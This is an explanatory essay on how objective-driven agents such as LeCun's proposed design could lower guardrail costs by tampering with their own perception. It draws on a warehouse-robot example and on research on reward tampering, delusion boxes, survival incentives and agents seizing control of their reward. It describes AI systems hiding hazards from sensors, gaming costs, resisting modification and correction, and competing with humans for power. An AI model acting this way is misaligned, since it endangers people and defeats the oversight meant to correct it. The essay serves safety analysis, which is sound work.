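# Agents that lower their costs by manipulating what they perceive

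## How an agent computes costs from what it perceives

An objective-driven agent is an AI system that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A cost is a number that represents something the designers want less of, such as distance from a goal or danger to a bystander. Machine learning researchers more often use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The agent has no direct access to the world, so it computes its costs from sensor data. An action can therefore lower a cost by changing the world or by changing only the data. For example, a robot that is too close to a person can move away, or it can point its camera at the wall.

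The possibility matters most for designs that rely on costs to keep the agent safe. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a prominent one. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches an agent whose behavior follows from a set of costs and a learned model of the world. LeCun expected that building the agent would probably take many years. He has since left Meta, where he wrote the paper, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach, according to Brown University (2026).

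### From observation to action

Take a warehouse robot that has to carry a crate to the far end of an aisle. A person is standing in the aisle.

At each time step, the robot's sensors produce an observation made up of raw data: camera pixels, wheel readings and battery charge. A perception module called the encoder turns the observation into an encoded state, a list of numbers that should keep what matters for the task and drop the rest. If the encoder works well, these numbers encode the positions of the robot and the person.

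The world model then takes an encoded state and a candidate action and predicts the encoded state that would follow. LeCun sums this up as "state, action, next state" in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He thinks pixels are too unpredictable for the model to generate an image of the future aisle, so he wants the prediction to stay in the encoded space throughout. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a predicted trajectory, with one encoded state per time step.

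Cost functions then turn the predicted states into numbers, and the planner (LeCun calls it the actor) searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost. If the costs and the world model are smooth enough, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total and adjust the actions accordingly. Otherwise it can use a method such as tree search. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new observation, and plans again.

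Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control, and LeCun traces its use of predictive models to the 1950s. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) point out that the new element is that the agent learns its world model from data. LeCun's design also has a faster mode, in which a trained policy maps the encoded state directly to an action. Because that policy learns by imitating the planner's results, it would also reproduce the planner's bad behavior.

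### The planner's objective

Let o be the current observation, Enc the encoder, and s(0) = Enc(o) the current encoded state. Let a(t) be the action at step t and Pred the world model, so that s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)). For a plan that runs T steps ahead, the planner chooses a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimize

J = K(s(T)) + Σ G(s(t)) + Σ I(s(t)),

where both sums run over the predicted states s(1), …, s(T).

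K is the task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the completed task. G is the guardrail cost, a penalty for unsafe states. The planner sums G over the whole trajectory because a plan that ends safely can still injure someone along the way. I is the intrinsic cost, a fixed function that training does not change, which covers ongoing concerns such as damage and wasted energy. All three costs are computed from encoded states rather than from the world itself.

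This formula merges two versions of the proposal. In the 2022 paper, the cost of a state is the sum of its intrinsic cost and a critic's prediction of future intrinsic cost. The critic makes this prediction from the current encoded state, so the agent need not simulate the distant future step by step. It is trained on stored records of past states and the costs that followed them. The paper includes guardrails as terms in the intrinsic cost, while LeCun's later lectures draw the task cost and the guardrail costs as separate boxes. How the costs are divided matters little for tampering, since all of these functions take the same kind of input.

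In working systems the task cost can be a comparison of encodings. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), presented at Brown University in April 2026, includes a diagram of the robot planner DINO-WM in which the only cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the encoding of a target state. Such a distance can be a poor measure of real progress. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a planner of this family on goals 25 and 100 steps away. With the developers' published objective, success fell from 94% on the near goals to 26% on the far ones. With the same world model and a cost trained to estimate how reachable the goal was, success was 98% on both. (On the developers' released version of the model, which predicted less accurately, a cruder position-based cost did better than the trained one, 70% against 34%.) The experiment involved no tampering, but it shows that a cost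 computed from encoded states can be inaccurate in an ordinary situation even when the world model contains the information needed for an accurate one.

### What LeCun claims for the guardrails

In the 2022 paper, LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as "hard-wired (immutable, non trainable)". Its input is the current state from the perception module or a future state from the world model. For a robot, he suggests terms for force overloads, dangerous heat and low battery, and adds social terms, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. LeCun wants the cost to be immutable because the agent could drift toward bad behavior if learning or outside modification could change it.

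The intrinsic cost is not entirely immutable, because another module, the configurator, can change the weights on the cost terms so that the agent focuses on different subgoals at different times. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He prefers to leave flexible adjustment to the critic.

LeCun's safety claims became stronger over the following years. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and concluded that they can make systems "safe by construction". In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he rejected Yoshua Bengio's recommendation to build advanced AI without goals. LeCun wants systems that can only fulfill the goals people give them and that must,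 by construction, respect the guardrails.

The current version of the design, presented in the April 2026 lecture, has perception, a world model, a task cost on the final state, guardrail costs on the predicted states, and a search for actions that accomplish the task "subject to safety guardrails". The text of the slides still includes a critic but does not mention an intrinsic cost. AMI Labs uses the same phrase about guardrails in its public statement of purpose, which does not explain how a guardrail cost would be computed or which sensors it would use. More detail may have to wait, as Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). In Seoul in October, LeCun still said that better architecture and safety engineering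 can control the risks of more autonomous AI, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

LeCun does not claim to have finished the details. In the Harvard slides, he lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve, and he proposes getting alignment right through trial and error in sandboxed systems. He compares designing objectives to making laws, which he thinks people already know how to do.

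### A fixed function with open inputs

"By construction" is a fair description of part of this. If the search works, the planner will return a plan with a low predicted cost, and training cannot change how an immutable guardrail scores the same encoded state. But a low predicted cost only means the aisle is safe if the encoded state reflects what is in the aisle. Making the cost function immutable doesn't ensure that, because the function's inputs can still be influenced.

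An agent's actions influence what it perceives, and therefore its costs. LeCun writes this dependence as a chain, "cost ← perception ← world ← action". He uses it to explain that an agent needs a world model because it cannot calculate gradients through the real world, but the chain also shows where an action can affect the cost. Sensors are another such place. LeCun lists moving its own sensors as one way for an agent to gather training data, with steerable range and heat sensors as examples. Steerable sensors are a sensible feature for a robot, but they also give it actions that mostly change what it perceives.

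Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on how to write a safe intrinsic cost, raises this problem with the 2022 paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He starts from the suggested cost term for human joy. He guesses that designers would have people label video frames, train a neural network to reproduce the labels, and then freeze the network inside the cost module. The network would then be immutable, as LeCun requires. But an agent that edits videos for itself might find that certain odd textures push the network's score far beyond anything a happy person would produce, and it could then play those textures on a loop. Byrnes admits that he is filling in a sketch and that LeCun may have had something else in mind. Still, it is hard to see how a cost could detect joy without some learned component, and freezing that component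 would also preserve its mistakes.

The warehouse robot is a simpler case, which involves no strange textures or network errors. Suppose the guardrail reads a single camera, which the robot can steer, and the robot can find its way down the aisle with its other sensors. The robot has three possible plans. It can wait for the person to leave, but then it won't reach its goal before the planning period ends. It can proceed past the person. Or it can turn the camera away and then proceed, in which case the small effort of turning the camera counts as an intrinsic cost.

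| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Effort | Total | Guardrail cost if the camera stayed on the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person to leave | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn the camera away, then proceed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The planner picks the third plan, which has a total cost of 1. This plan puts the person in the aisle in the same danger as the second plan does. If the guardrail had still been able to see the aisle, the third plan's total cost would have been 11, and it would have ranked last.

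Raising the penalty does not stop the robot from choosing the camera plan. If the designers multiply the guardrail cost by a hundred, proceeding costs 1,000, but waiting still costs 4 and turning the camera still costs 1. Treating the guardrail as an absolute constraint, which may be what "subject to" means in the lecture, does not help either. It rules out proceeding in plain view, and the camera plan has the lower cost of the two that remain. The robot turns the camera only because the guardrail is strong. If the penalty for passing the person were less than 1, the robot would drive on without turning the camera.

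A more accurate world model does not necessarily help either. In LeCun's scheme, the world model learns by comparing its predicted state with the encoded state at the next step. If the encoder produces a state with no person in it when the agent faces a wall, a perfect world model predicts that state, and the predicted guardrail cost of 0 matches the cost the guardrail will compute. This could change if the encoded state kept track of people who had dropped out of view. LeCun's world model is meant to fill in what perception misses, so his agent might keep track of them, but the paper does not require the guardrail cost to be computed from a state that does.

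The designers could make waiting the lowest-cost plan again by adding a cost of more than 3 for turning the camera away from the aisle, or by adding a guardrail that treats a missing view as dangerous. Both fixes require the designers to have thought of the camera. They would also have to think of a crate that the robot happens to carry in front of the lens, and of a route that keeps the person in the camera's blind spot without the robot touching the camera.

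## What counts as tampering with perception

The robot can lower its guardrail cost by turning the camera, carrying a crate in front of the lens or keeping the person in a blind spot, all of which leave the person in the same danger. Only the first moves a sensor, so a definition that covers all three has to describe the relation between the world and the data. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a definition for agents that maximize rewards, but it applies to costs as well.

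### An observation function with an intended range

They write the observation at time t as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t).

Here S_t is the state of the world, not the agent's encoded state. It contains the task-relevant features, the facts that decide whether the task is going well. Θ^O_t describes how those features relate to the observation at that moment, for example whether something covers the lens or a receiver is faulty. The agent tampers with its input if it causes Θ^O_t to fall outside the range the designers intended. The range has to allow some variation, because an agent changes the relation whenever it turns its head.

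In LeCun's design, what the agent perceives also depends on its encoder, so an agent that altered its encoder to no longer register people would be tampering with its input, even if the camera was clean and pointed at the aisle.

In a footnote, the paper defines the relation as the effect that changing a task-relevant feature would have on the function's input a little later, and acknowledges that this definition is loose. This suggests a practical test, which is to put a person in the aisle and check whether the guardrail's input changes. It changes if the camera has a clear view of the aisle, but not if the camera faces the wall, a crate blocks the lens, or the person is standing in the blind spot.

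The restriction to task-relevant features matters because of a case the paper mentions, where the agent puts a picture in front of its camera. Suppose the warehouse robot hangs up a photograph of an empty aisle. The camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the full state of the world and the image is unchanged. Under a definition based on that relation, this would not be tampering. But the designers care about whether someone is in the aisle, and a person can now walk in or out without changing the image.

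The paper's example is a gridworld, a small simulated board on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and it is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest observation of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits. The fake covers one of the four visible tiles and moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Another tile adds fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

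The board has one real diamond, so an agent that does the task properly never sees more than one in the goal area. An agent gets the most reward by collecting fake diamonds until all four visible tiles show diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the paper's notation, the positions of the real objects belong to S_t, and the fake diamonds, which are taped pictures, belong to Θ^O_t. The designers intended a view with no pictures, so even one fake diamond is input tampering.

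### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

The warehouse robot could also get an undeserved low guardrail cost in ways that do not involve its inputs.

| What the robot does | What goes wrong | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds past the person just outside the zone that the guardrail penalizes | The designers made the zone too small; the inputs and the code are intact | Gaming |
| Points the camera at the wall and drives past | The data no longer depend on whether a person is there | Input tampering |
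| Rewrites the guardrail so that it always returns 0 | The function is no longer the one the designers installed | Cost-function tampering |
| Hides near misses from the people whose ratings train the guardrail | The ratings train the function to accept dangerous driving | Feedback tampering, a form of cost-function tampering |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate cost-function tampering with another version of the gridworld. Two numbers determine how much reward the agent gets for each rock and each diamond. At the start they are wrongly set to reward rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects them if the agent comes by. The agent can also flip either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. The optimal policy for a standard reward maximizer is to set both to +1 and collect everything. The agent's observations remain accurate throughout. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering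 here, because the designers assumed the agent would let itself be corrected. LeCun's immutable intrinsic cost would rule out this kind of tampering if it really could not be changed.

The boundary between gaming and input tampering is less clear. The 2021 paper excludes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction, but later calls input tampering a specific variety of gaming, in which a false input makes the function return the wrong value. Both descriptions make sense. A guardrail that treats a view of a wall as safe has a flaw, and the robot exploits the flaw by producing that view. Everitt had drawn a clearer distinction in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Defining AI wireheading*, where he said that an agent games the process that computes its reward if it exploits a mistake in the process, and tampers with the process if it modifies it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues,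 2020) makes a similar distinction. Gaming is possible when the feedback that designers supply does not represent what they want, and tampering is possible when the agent can corrupt the feedback. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different fixes. A better cost function can stop gaming, but it may be useless if the agent controls the function's input.

"Wireheading" is a less reliable word. It comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into the reward centers of their brains. Everitt and colleagues list the rats as an example of tampering with the reward function. But in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) describes the same experiments as precisely analogous to the delusion box, a hypothetical device that rewrites an agent's observations.

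Later writers have both narrowed and broadened the term "wireheading". *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and classifies sensor tampering separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, applies it to agents that physically interfere with the way their reward is computed, including the sensor that counts the score in a board game. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, include tampering with rewards, observations and the agent's beliefs. They conjecture that the only other kind of misalignment is specification gaming.

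The meaning of "wireheading" has kept shifting. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the measurement process, and call it the subset of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation channel. They studied language models that grade their own answers and receive the grade as their reward, and found that the models inflated their grades. Under their definition, turning a camera to the wall is a textbook case of wireheading, but *Clarifying wireheading terminology* doesn't count it as one, a confusion that the term "input tampering" avoids.

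### Hard cases

Everitt and colleagues use head-turning as their example of permissible variation. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has to look around, and its designers know that the view will change. But the robot that turned its camera to the wall before driving past a person was also turning its head. The camera's angle alone does not separate the two cases, since a parked robot may innocently look at the same wall. Driving past the person with the camera on the wall is tampering because the designers assumed the camera would cover the aisle while the robot drove down it. The intended range therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing. The paper's definition of input tampering gives only a range for Θ^O, but its definition of reward-function tampering uses conditions on combinations of state and action. Designers could state the range for inputs in the same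 way.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes, and so closes its eyes. This is input tampering, because once the robot's eyes are shut, dirt can come or go without affecting the input, which the designers surely meant to show the dirt. *Concrete Problems* does not count this as wireheading. It lists the case under goals that the agent can only partly observe, which puts more of the blame on the designers, who rewarded a view without messes because they could not directly reward an office without messes. That is a fair criticism of the reward function, but the robot still had to block its own view to exploit the mistake.

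Deliberately cleaning a dirty lens also changes Θ^O, but it is not tampering, because it brings the relation back into the intended range, much as the fifth fake diamond does in the gridworld. A robot that leaves the lens dirty because the dirt hides messes is harder to classify. It has not touched anything, but it could have restored its view, and Everitt and colleagues already treat avoiding the user as tampering with the reward function. Counting the neglected lens as tampering seems consistent with that, at least if the designers expected the robot to keep its lens clean. Kumar and colleagues are more cautious, writing that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that a feedback mechanism needs.

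Everitt and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. This is input tampering because, although the car did not create the bug, using it makes the GPS reading stop tracking the car's location, which is the feature that matters for the task. If the receiver failed without any action by the car, and the car stopped because it seemed to have arrived, this would be an ordinary sensor failure. If the designers had defined arrival as being within 500 meters of the address, and the car parked on the wrong side of a river, it would be gaming, because the GPS reading would be correct.

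The same list of examples includes virtual reality, which people build partly to fool their own reward functions about their circumstances. A headset does to the eye what the photograph does to the camera, so it counts as input tampering if the eye's job is to show the wearer's surroundings. But nobody designed the eye, so its "intended range" is a figure of speech. For an artificial agent, whether using simulated input is tampering depends on the assignment. If the designers tell the warehouse robot to rehearse a delivery in simulation, it does nothing wrong by computing its costs from simulated images, but it is tampering if it feeds itself the same images while driving through the real warehouse.

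The frozen network in Byrnes's post on LeCun's paper scores people's company, praise and pain as well as their joy. Byrnes imagines that the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they are so delirious that they thank it for the drugs. The network might give this scene the highest scores for joy and praise and detect no pain. Byrnes thinks that some failure of this general kind is likely, though he does not say that the AI would necessarily do this.

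Whether drugging people into praising an AI counts as tampering depends on what the praise is for. LeCun suggests that the agent should find people's praise rewarding in itself. On that reading, the failure is gaming, because the drugged people really are praising the AI and the camera shows them accurately, so protecting the camera would not help them. But designers might use praise to measure something else, such as whether people approve of how the AI treats them. The people would then be part of the measuring apparatus, so drugging them would be input tampering. Everitt and colleagues take this second view of social media algorithms. Stuart Russell has suggested that these algorithms may influence users' emotions to get more likes, and Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering if it happens and if the intended task is to serve useful content. The looped videos from the same post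 by Byrnes are input tampering on either reading, because everyone could leave the room without affecting the score.

### Dependence on the designers' purposes

Several of these answers depended on what the designers wanted, so one could object that "intended range" is not a property of the system. Two physically identical robots could run the same program and turn their cameras to the same wall, but only one would be tampering, because only its designers wanted the camera on the aisle.

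Armstrong accepts this consequence for wireheading. If people enter an AI in a contest and only want it to get the highest score, no matter how, an AI that takes control of the score has done what they wanted. Everitt and colleagues similarly concede that one cannot identify tampering with the reward function in a standard Markov decision process, which describes an environment mathematically by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Someone must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the designers took for granted.

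Africa and Ting offer a formal test that does not mention intentions. An action is task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state of the world, so that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). Given the new state s′, the probability of observation o does not depend on the action a. Wireheading means choosing an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit the observation channel. The test suits their experiment, where the model picks the number that becomes its reward. It works less well for a robot, because a camera is itself part of the world. If s′ includes the camera's direction and the objects in front of it, then turning the camera and hanging up a photograph both act through the state, so both pass as task-focused. If s′ leaves out the camera's direction, even an innocent glance to the side fails. The designers could choose s′ so that only harmful actions fail, but then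 the test would depend on their purposes through the choice of variables. Majha and colleagues face the same problem in their own diagrams, and describe where to draw the boundary between state and observation as a difficult modeling choice.

Armstrong tries to make the concept more definite by looking at size. He says an agent wireheads when it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving toward the goal that the channel is supposed to measure. For example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible but has not wireheaded, because it changed air pressure on the intended scale. Armstrong points out that the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, so some cases in between must be ambiguous. A commenter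 replied that no reasonably simple objective would lead an agent to build the medium-sized domes. That may make the ambiguous cases rare, but the definition still requires someone to specify the goal.

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, comes closer to a physical measurement. It is a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback in objects the agent can push around. One type of storage represents a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. Experimenters can measure how much the feedback has been corrupted by comparing the number written to the blocks with the number later read from them. But corruption can be accidental, or affect only feedback that does not matter for the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend considering the corruption measure together with performance on the true task, which the environment's designer has to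 specify.

The objection is correct, but its consequences are limited. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total cost, whatever anyone calls it. The designers' purposes determine which features matter and how much the input must respond to them. Once those are settled, whether the input still responds enough is a physical fact that experiments can test.

This also suggests a better way to specify the intended range than listing forbidden tricks. The designers could require that, whenever the robot is moving, a person who steps into its path changes the guardrail's input within one time step. This condition covers the steered camera, the crate, the blind spot and the photograph, even if nobody thought of them in advance. Checking the condition is harder. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function takes a string of bits, so one can query it with any input, but the relation between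 the world and that input is more difficult to query. Engineers can run a guardrail on a million recorded images overnight, but they have to put a person in the aisle, or use a simulation they have good reason to trust, to find out whether the person would show up in the images at all.

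## The argument that a capable agent will falsify its inputs

The camera plan won in the warehouse example because of the particular costs there. There are two theoretical arguments for a more general conclusion, that a sufficiently capable agent will falsify its inputs if it can and its score depends on them. The older argument is about agents whose scoring rule is part of their definition, like the agent LeCun proposes, and the newer one is about agents that must learn from experience what earns them reward.

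### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation e(t), the agent receives o(t) = d(e(t)), where d is the agent's chosen program. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

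Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. The utility is computed from the agent's history of actions and observations, so an event that leaves no trace in the observations cannot affect it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists, that the inner environment cannot read the box's program, and, for now, that nothing can damage the agent.

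They compare four agents, which differ mainly in what counts as utility. The reward seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the mean reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

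P > P·r̄ + 1 − P, which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With a mean honest cost of c̄ = 1 − r̄, the threshold is 1/(1 + c̄). An agent with a mean honest cost of 0.5 will use the box once P exceeds 0.67. If its mean honest cost is 0.1, it has less to gain, so the threshold rises to 0.91.

These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent may switch at a lower P. If it would earn r̄ by honest work whether or not there is a box, it switches once P exceeds r̄, where r̄ is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If reaching for a box that does not exist does not interfere with its work, any positive P is enough to make it switch.

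*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates this bound and adds that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments" for "statements". Still, the reward seeker's case is simple enough that the result is hard to dispute if one accepts the premises. The premise to question is that utility depends only on what reaches the agent. Hibbard proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment instead.

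The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the agent needs at least m steps to fake observations that satisfy the goal, and n steps to reach the goal honestly. It uses the box if P, the probability that the box exists, is greater than 2^(m−n). If faking success takes one step and honest work takes four, the agent uses the box when P is greater than one in eight.

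The prediction seeker gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. The world behind the box is complicated, so the agent would make many mistakes while learning to predict it. Once the agent thinks there is probably a box, it can program the box to output something trivially predictable and never make a mistake again.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge seeker is the only one of these agents that will not use the box consistently, though it may use it occasionally. Its utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and an observation that it dictated to itself cannot rule out anything about the world behind the box. The most it can learn by using the box is that the box exists. They make this argument for an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

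They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized, while designers need a solution that works for many kinds of agents. His objection seems right. A knowledge-seeking robot would not stare at a blank wall for long, but it would also have no particular reason to deliver a crate, and it might value a near miss with a pedestrian for the information it provides.

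### An agent that needs to see

The reward seeker receives its reward as a separate part of the observation, so it can use the box to fake that part and let the rest through unchanged. Ring and Orseau point out that the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations themselves, and so no longer observe the world.

LeCun's agent is more like the goal seeker. It has no separate reward signal to overwrite, because it computes its costs from the same encoded state it uses for planning. This suggests an objection to the whole argument. A capable agent should foresee that it will act badly if it falsifies its observations.

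Everitt and colleagues agree that sharing observations "somewhat" curtails the incentive to tamper. How much depends on what the agent loses by not seeing. Suppose the warehouse robot needs the camera to find its way, and that with the camera on the wall it fails to deliver the crate with probability p. Failure has a task cost of 4, the same as waiting. The camera plan then has an expected cost of 1 + 4p, which is still lower than the cost of waiting as long as p is below 0.75. The robot would turn the camera away even if that made it fail in most of its attempts. (Crashing into a shelf would presumably add other costs, which would lower this figure.)

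The robot could also limit the loss by studying the aisle, planning its route, and turning the camera away only for the few seconds it takes to pass the person. Shared sensors therefore protect the guardrail only while the robot needs the same view the guardrail needs.

Everitt and colleagues add that if the agent and its reward function use different observations, this restraint disappears and the net incentive to tamper is stronger. For example, a robot loses nothing by blocking a separate guardrail camera that engineers add as a precaution. The camera still helps if it is out of the robot's reach, such as on the ceiling, because an attempt to block it will probably fail.

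### When tampering might fail

A delusion box always works, but real tampering may not. Suppose turning the camera hides the person from the guardrail with probability q. Otherwise, perhaps because a second camera covers the aisle, the robot incurs the full guardrail cost of 10 when it drives past. If the robot minimizes its expected cost and does not need the camera for navigation, the camera plan costs

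1 + 10(1 − q) = 11 − 10q.

Waiting costs 4, so tampering is better when q > 0.7.

Raising the guardrail cost makes no difference if the robot is certain that the camera plan will work, but it can deter a robot that is uncertain. With a guardrail cost of G, the robot carries out the plan only if q, the probability it assigns to the plan working, is greater than 1 − 3/G. Raising G from 10 to 1,000 raises this threshold from 0.7 to 0.997, so a robot that thinks the plan works nine times out of ten would then wait.

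But the robot may be able to remove the uncertainty. While parked at a safe distance, it can turn the camera and check whether the person disappears from its encoded state. The test has a cost of 1. If the trick works reliably, each later delivery with someone in the aisle has a cost of 1 instead of 4. Even if the robot initially gives the trick only a one-in-ten chance of working, the test lowers its expected total cost over four such deliveries. A planner that looks only one delivery ahead would not run this test on purpose, but the robot might still learn whether the trick works, because it looks around during ordinary work and its world model learns from the results.

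These numbers also show the limits of a more abstract analysis. Everitt and colleagues study tampering using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows leading from an agent's decisions through events in the world to its rewards. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In their diagram of input tampering, one path leads from the agent's action to the relation between world and observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward. Another path leads from the observation to the next action and on to later reward, which represents the value of observing the world accurately.

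Such a path shows only that an incentive is possible, as Everitt and colleagues agree. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does, so a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. They therefore conclude that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. If turning the camera took an effort of 5 instead of 1, the warehouse diagram would look the same, but the robot would wait. If the designers bolted the camera in place, the path through the camera's direction would vanish, though the paths through the crate and the blind spot would remain. Finding out whether an incentive is present requires comparing costs, as Ring and Orseau's inequality does.

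### Agents that can be modified

An agent that has found a way to tamper with its inputs also has something to lose. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that nothing can damage the agent, and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They compare the reward seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

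A special case allows only two possible programs, the original reward seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. An optimal reward seeker sets the box to show 1, so it gets a reward of 1 whenever its program was intact at the previous step and 0 otherwise. Its utility is then the same as the survival agent's, and the two behave identically. The original task influences what the reward seeker does only where the task affects its survival.

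This result depends on the agent already knowing its environment and still receiving true information about the outside world, so that it can see threats coming. More importantly, it depends on every possible modification leading to a reward of 0. If someone could replace the agent's program with one that left the box showing 1, the survival agent would resist, but the reward seeker would have no reason to. Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the result applies more generally, and that real reward seekers could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". A weaker version of this claim seems plausible. An agent that gets nearly perfect scores by tampering has reason to resist changes that would stop the tampering, even if it accepts other changes.

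The outcome is less clear for the goal seeker, because faking its goal means not watching for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue the goal honestly, although it may prefer the box if honest pursuit would be dangerous. In the warehouse, a robot that relied on the camera plan would have a reason to avoid the technician coming to bolt down its camera, but only if it could foresee the visit and the visit fell within its planning period.

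### Learning where reward comes from

In Ring and Orseau's paper, the designers give the agent its utility function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers agents that have to learn about their goal from observations. It argues that such an agent can never fully separate the reward it receives from what the reward refers to. A large reward may mean that the designers are satisfied with something in the world, or that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute the second possibility.

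Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box has a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Cohen gives the designers a perfect measure of what they want so that the outcome can't be blamed on a badly specified goal.

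The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward equally well. But the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records.

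Designers cannot easily correct this with more training. One of the podcast's hosts suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that this would require a signal, such as a button that designers press to cancel a reward. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He does not rule out that enough such complications could make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like people to investigate this possibility.

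The full argument has six assumptions. In the interview, Cohen is open about where most of them could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about where reward comes from at least as well as a human would | A policy for a narrow task, which can do well without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes the value of information | A very pessimistic agent that Cohen designed for this purpose |
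| It does not find the distal model vastly more plausible from the start | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any theory about computers on planet Earth |
| It can test the models at a small cost | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some that would let it gain enough power to secure its reward | An agent that can only show text to an operator sealed in the same room, and that gets no reward after the operator leaves |
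| It can beat weaker agents in a contest if winning is possible | Cohen gives no exception and thinks this is clearly true |

The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent will try to control its input. The last two lead Cohen and Hutter to conclude, in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and that an advanced enough agent would win. It would compete because it can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

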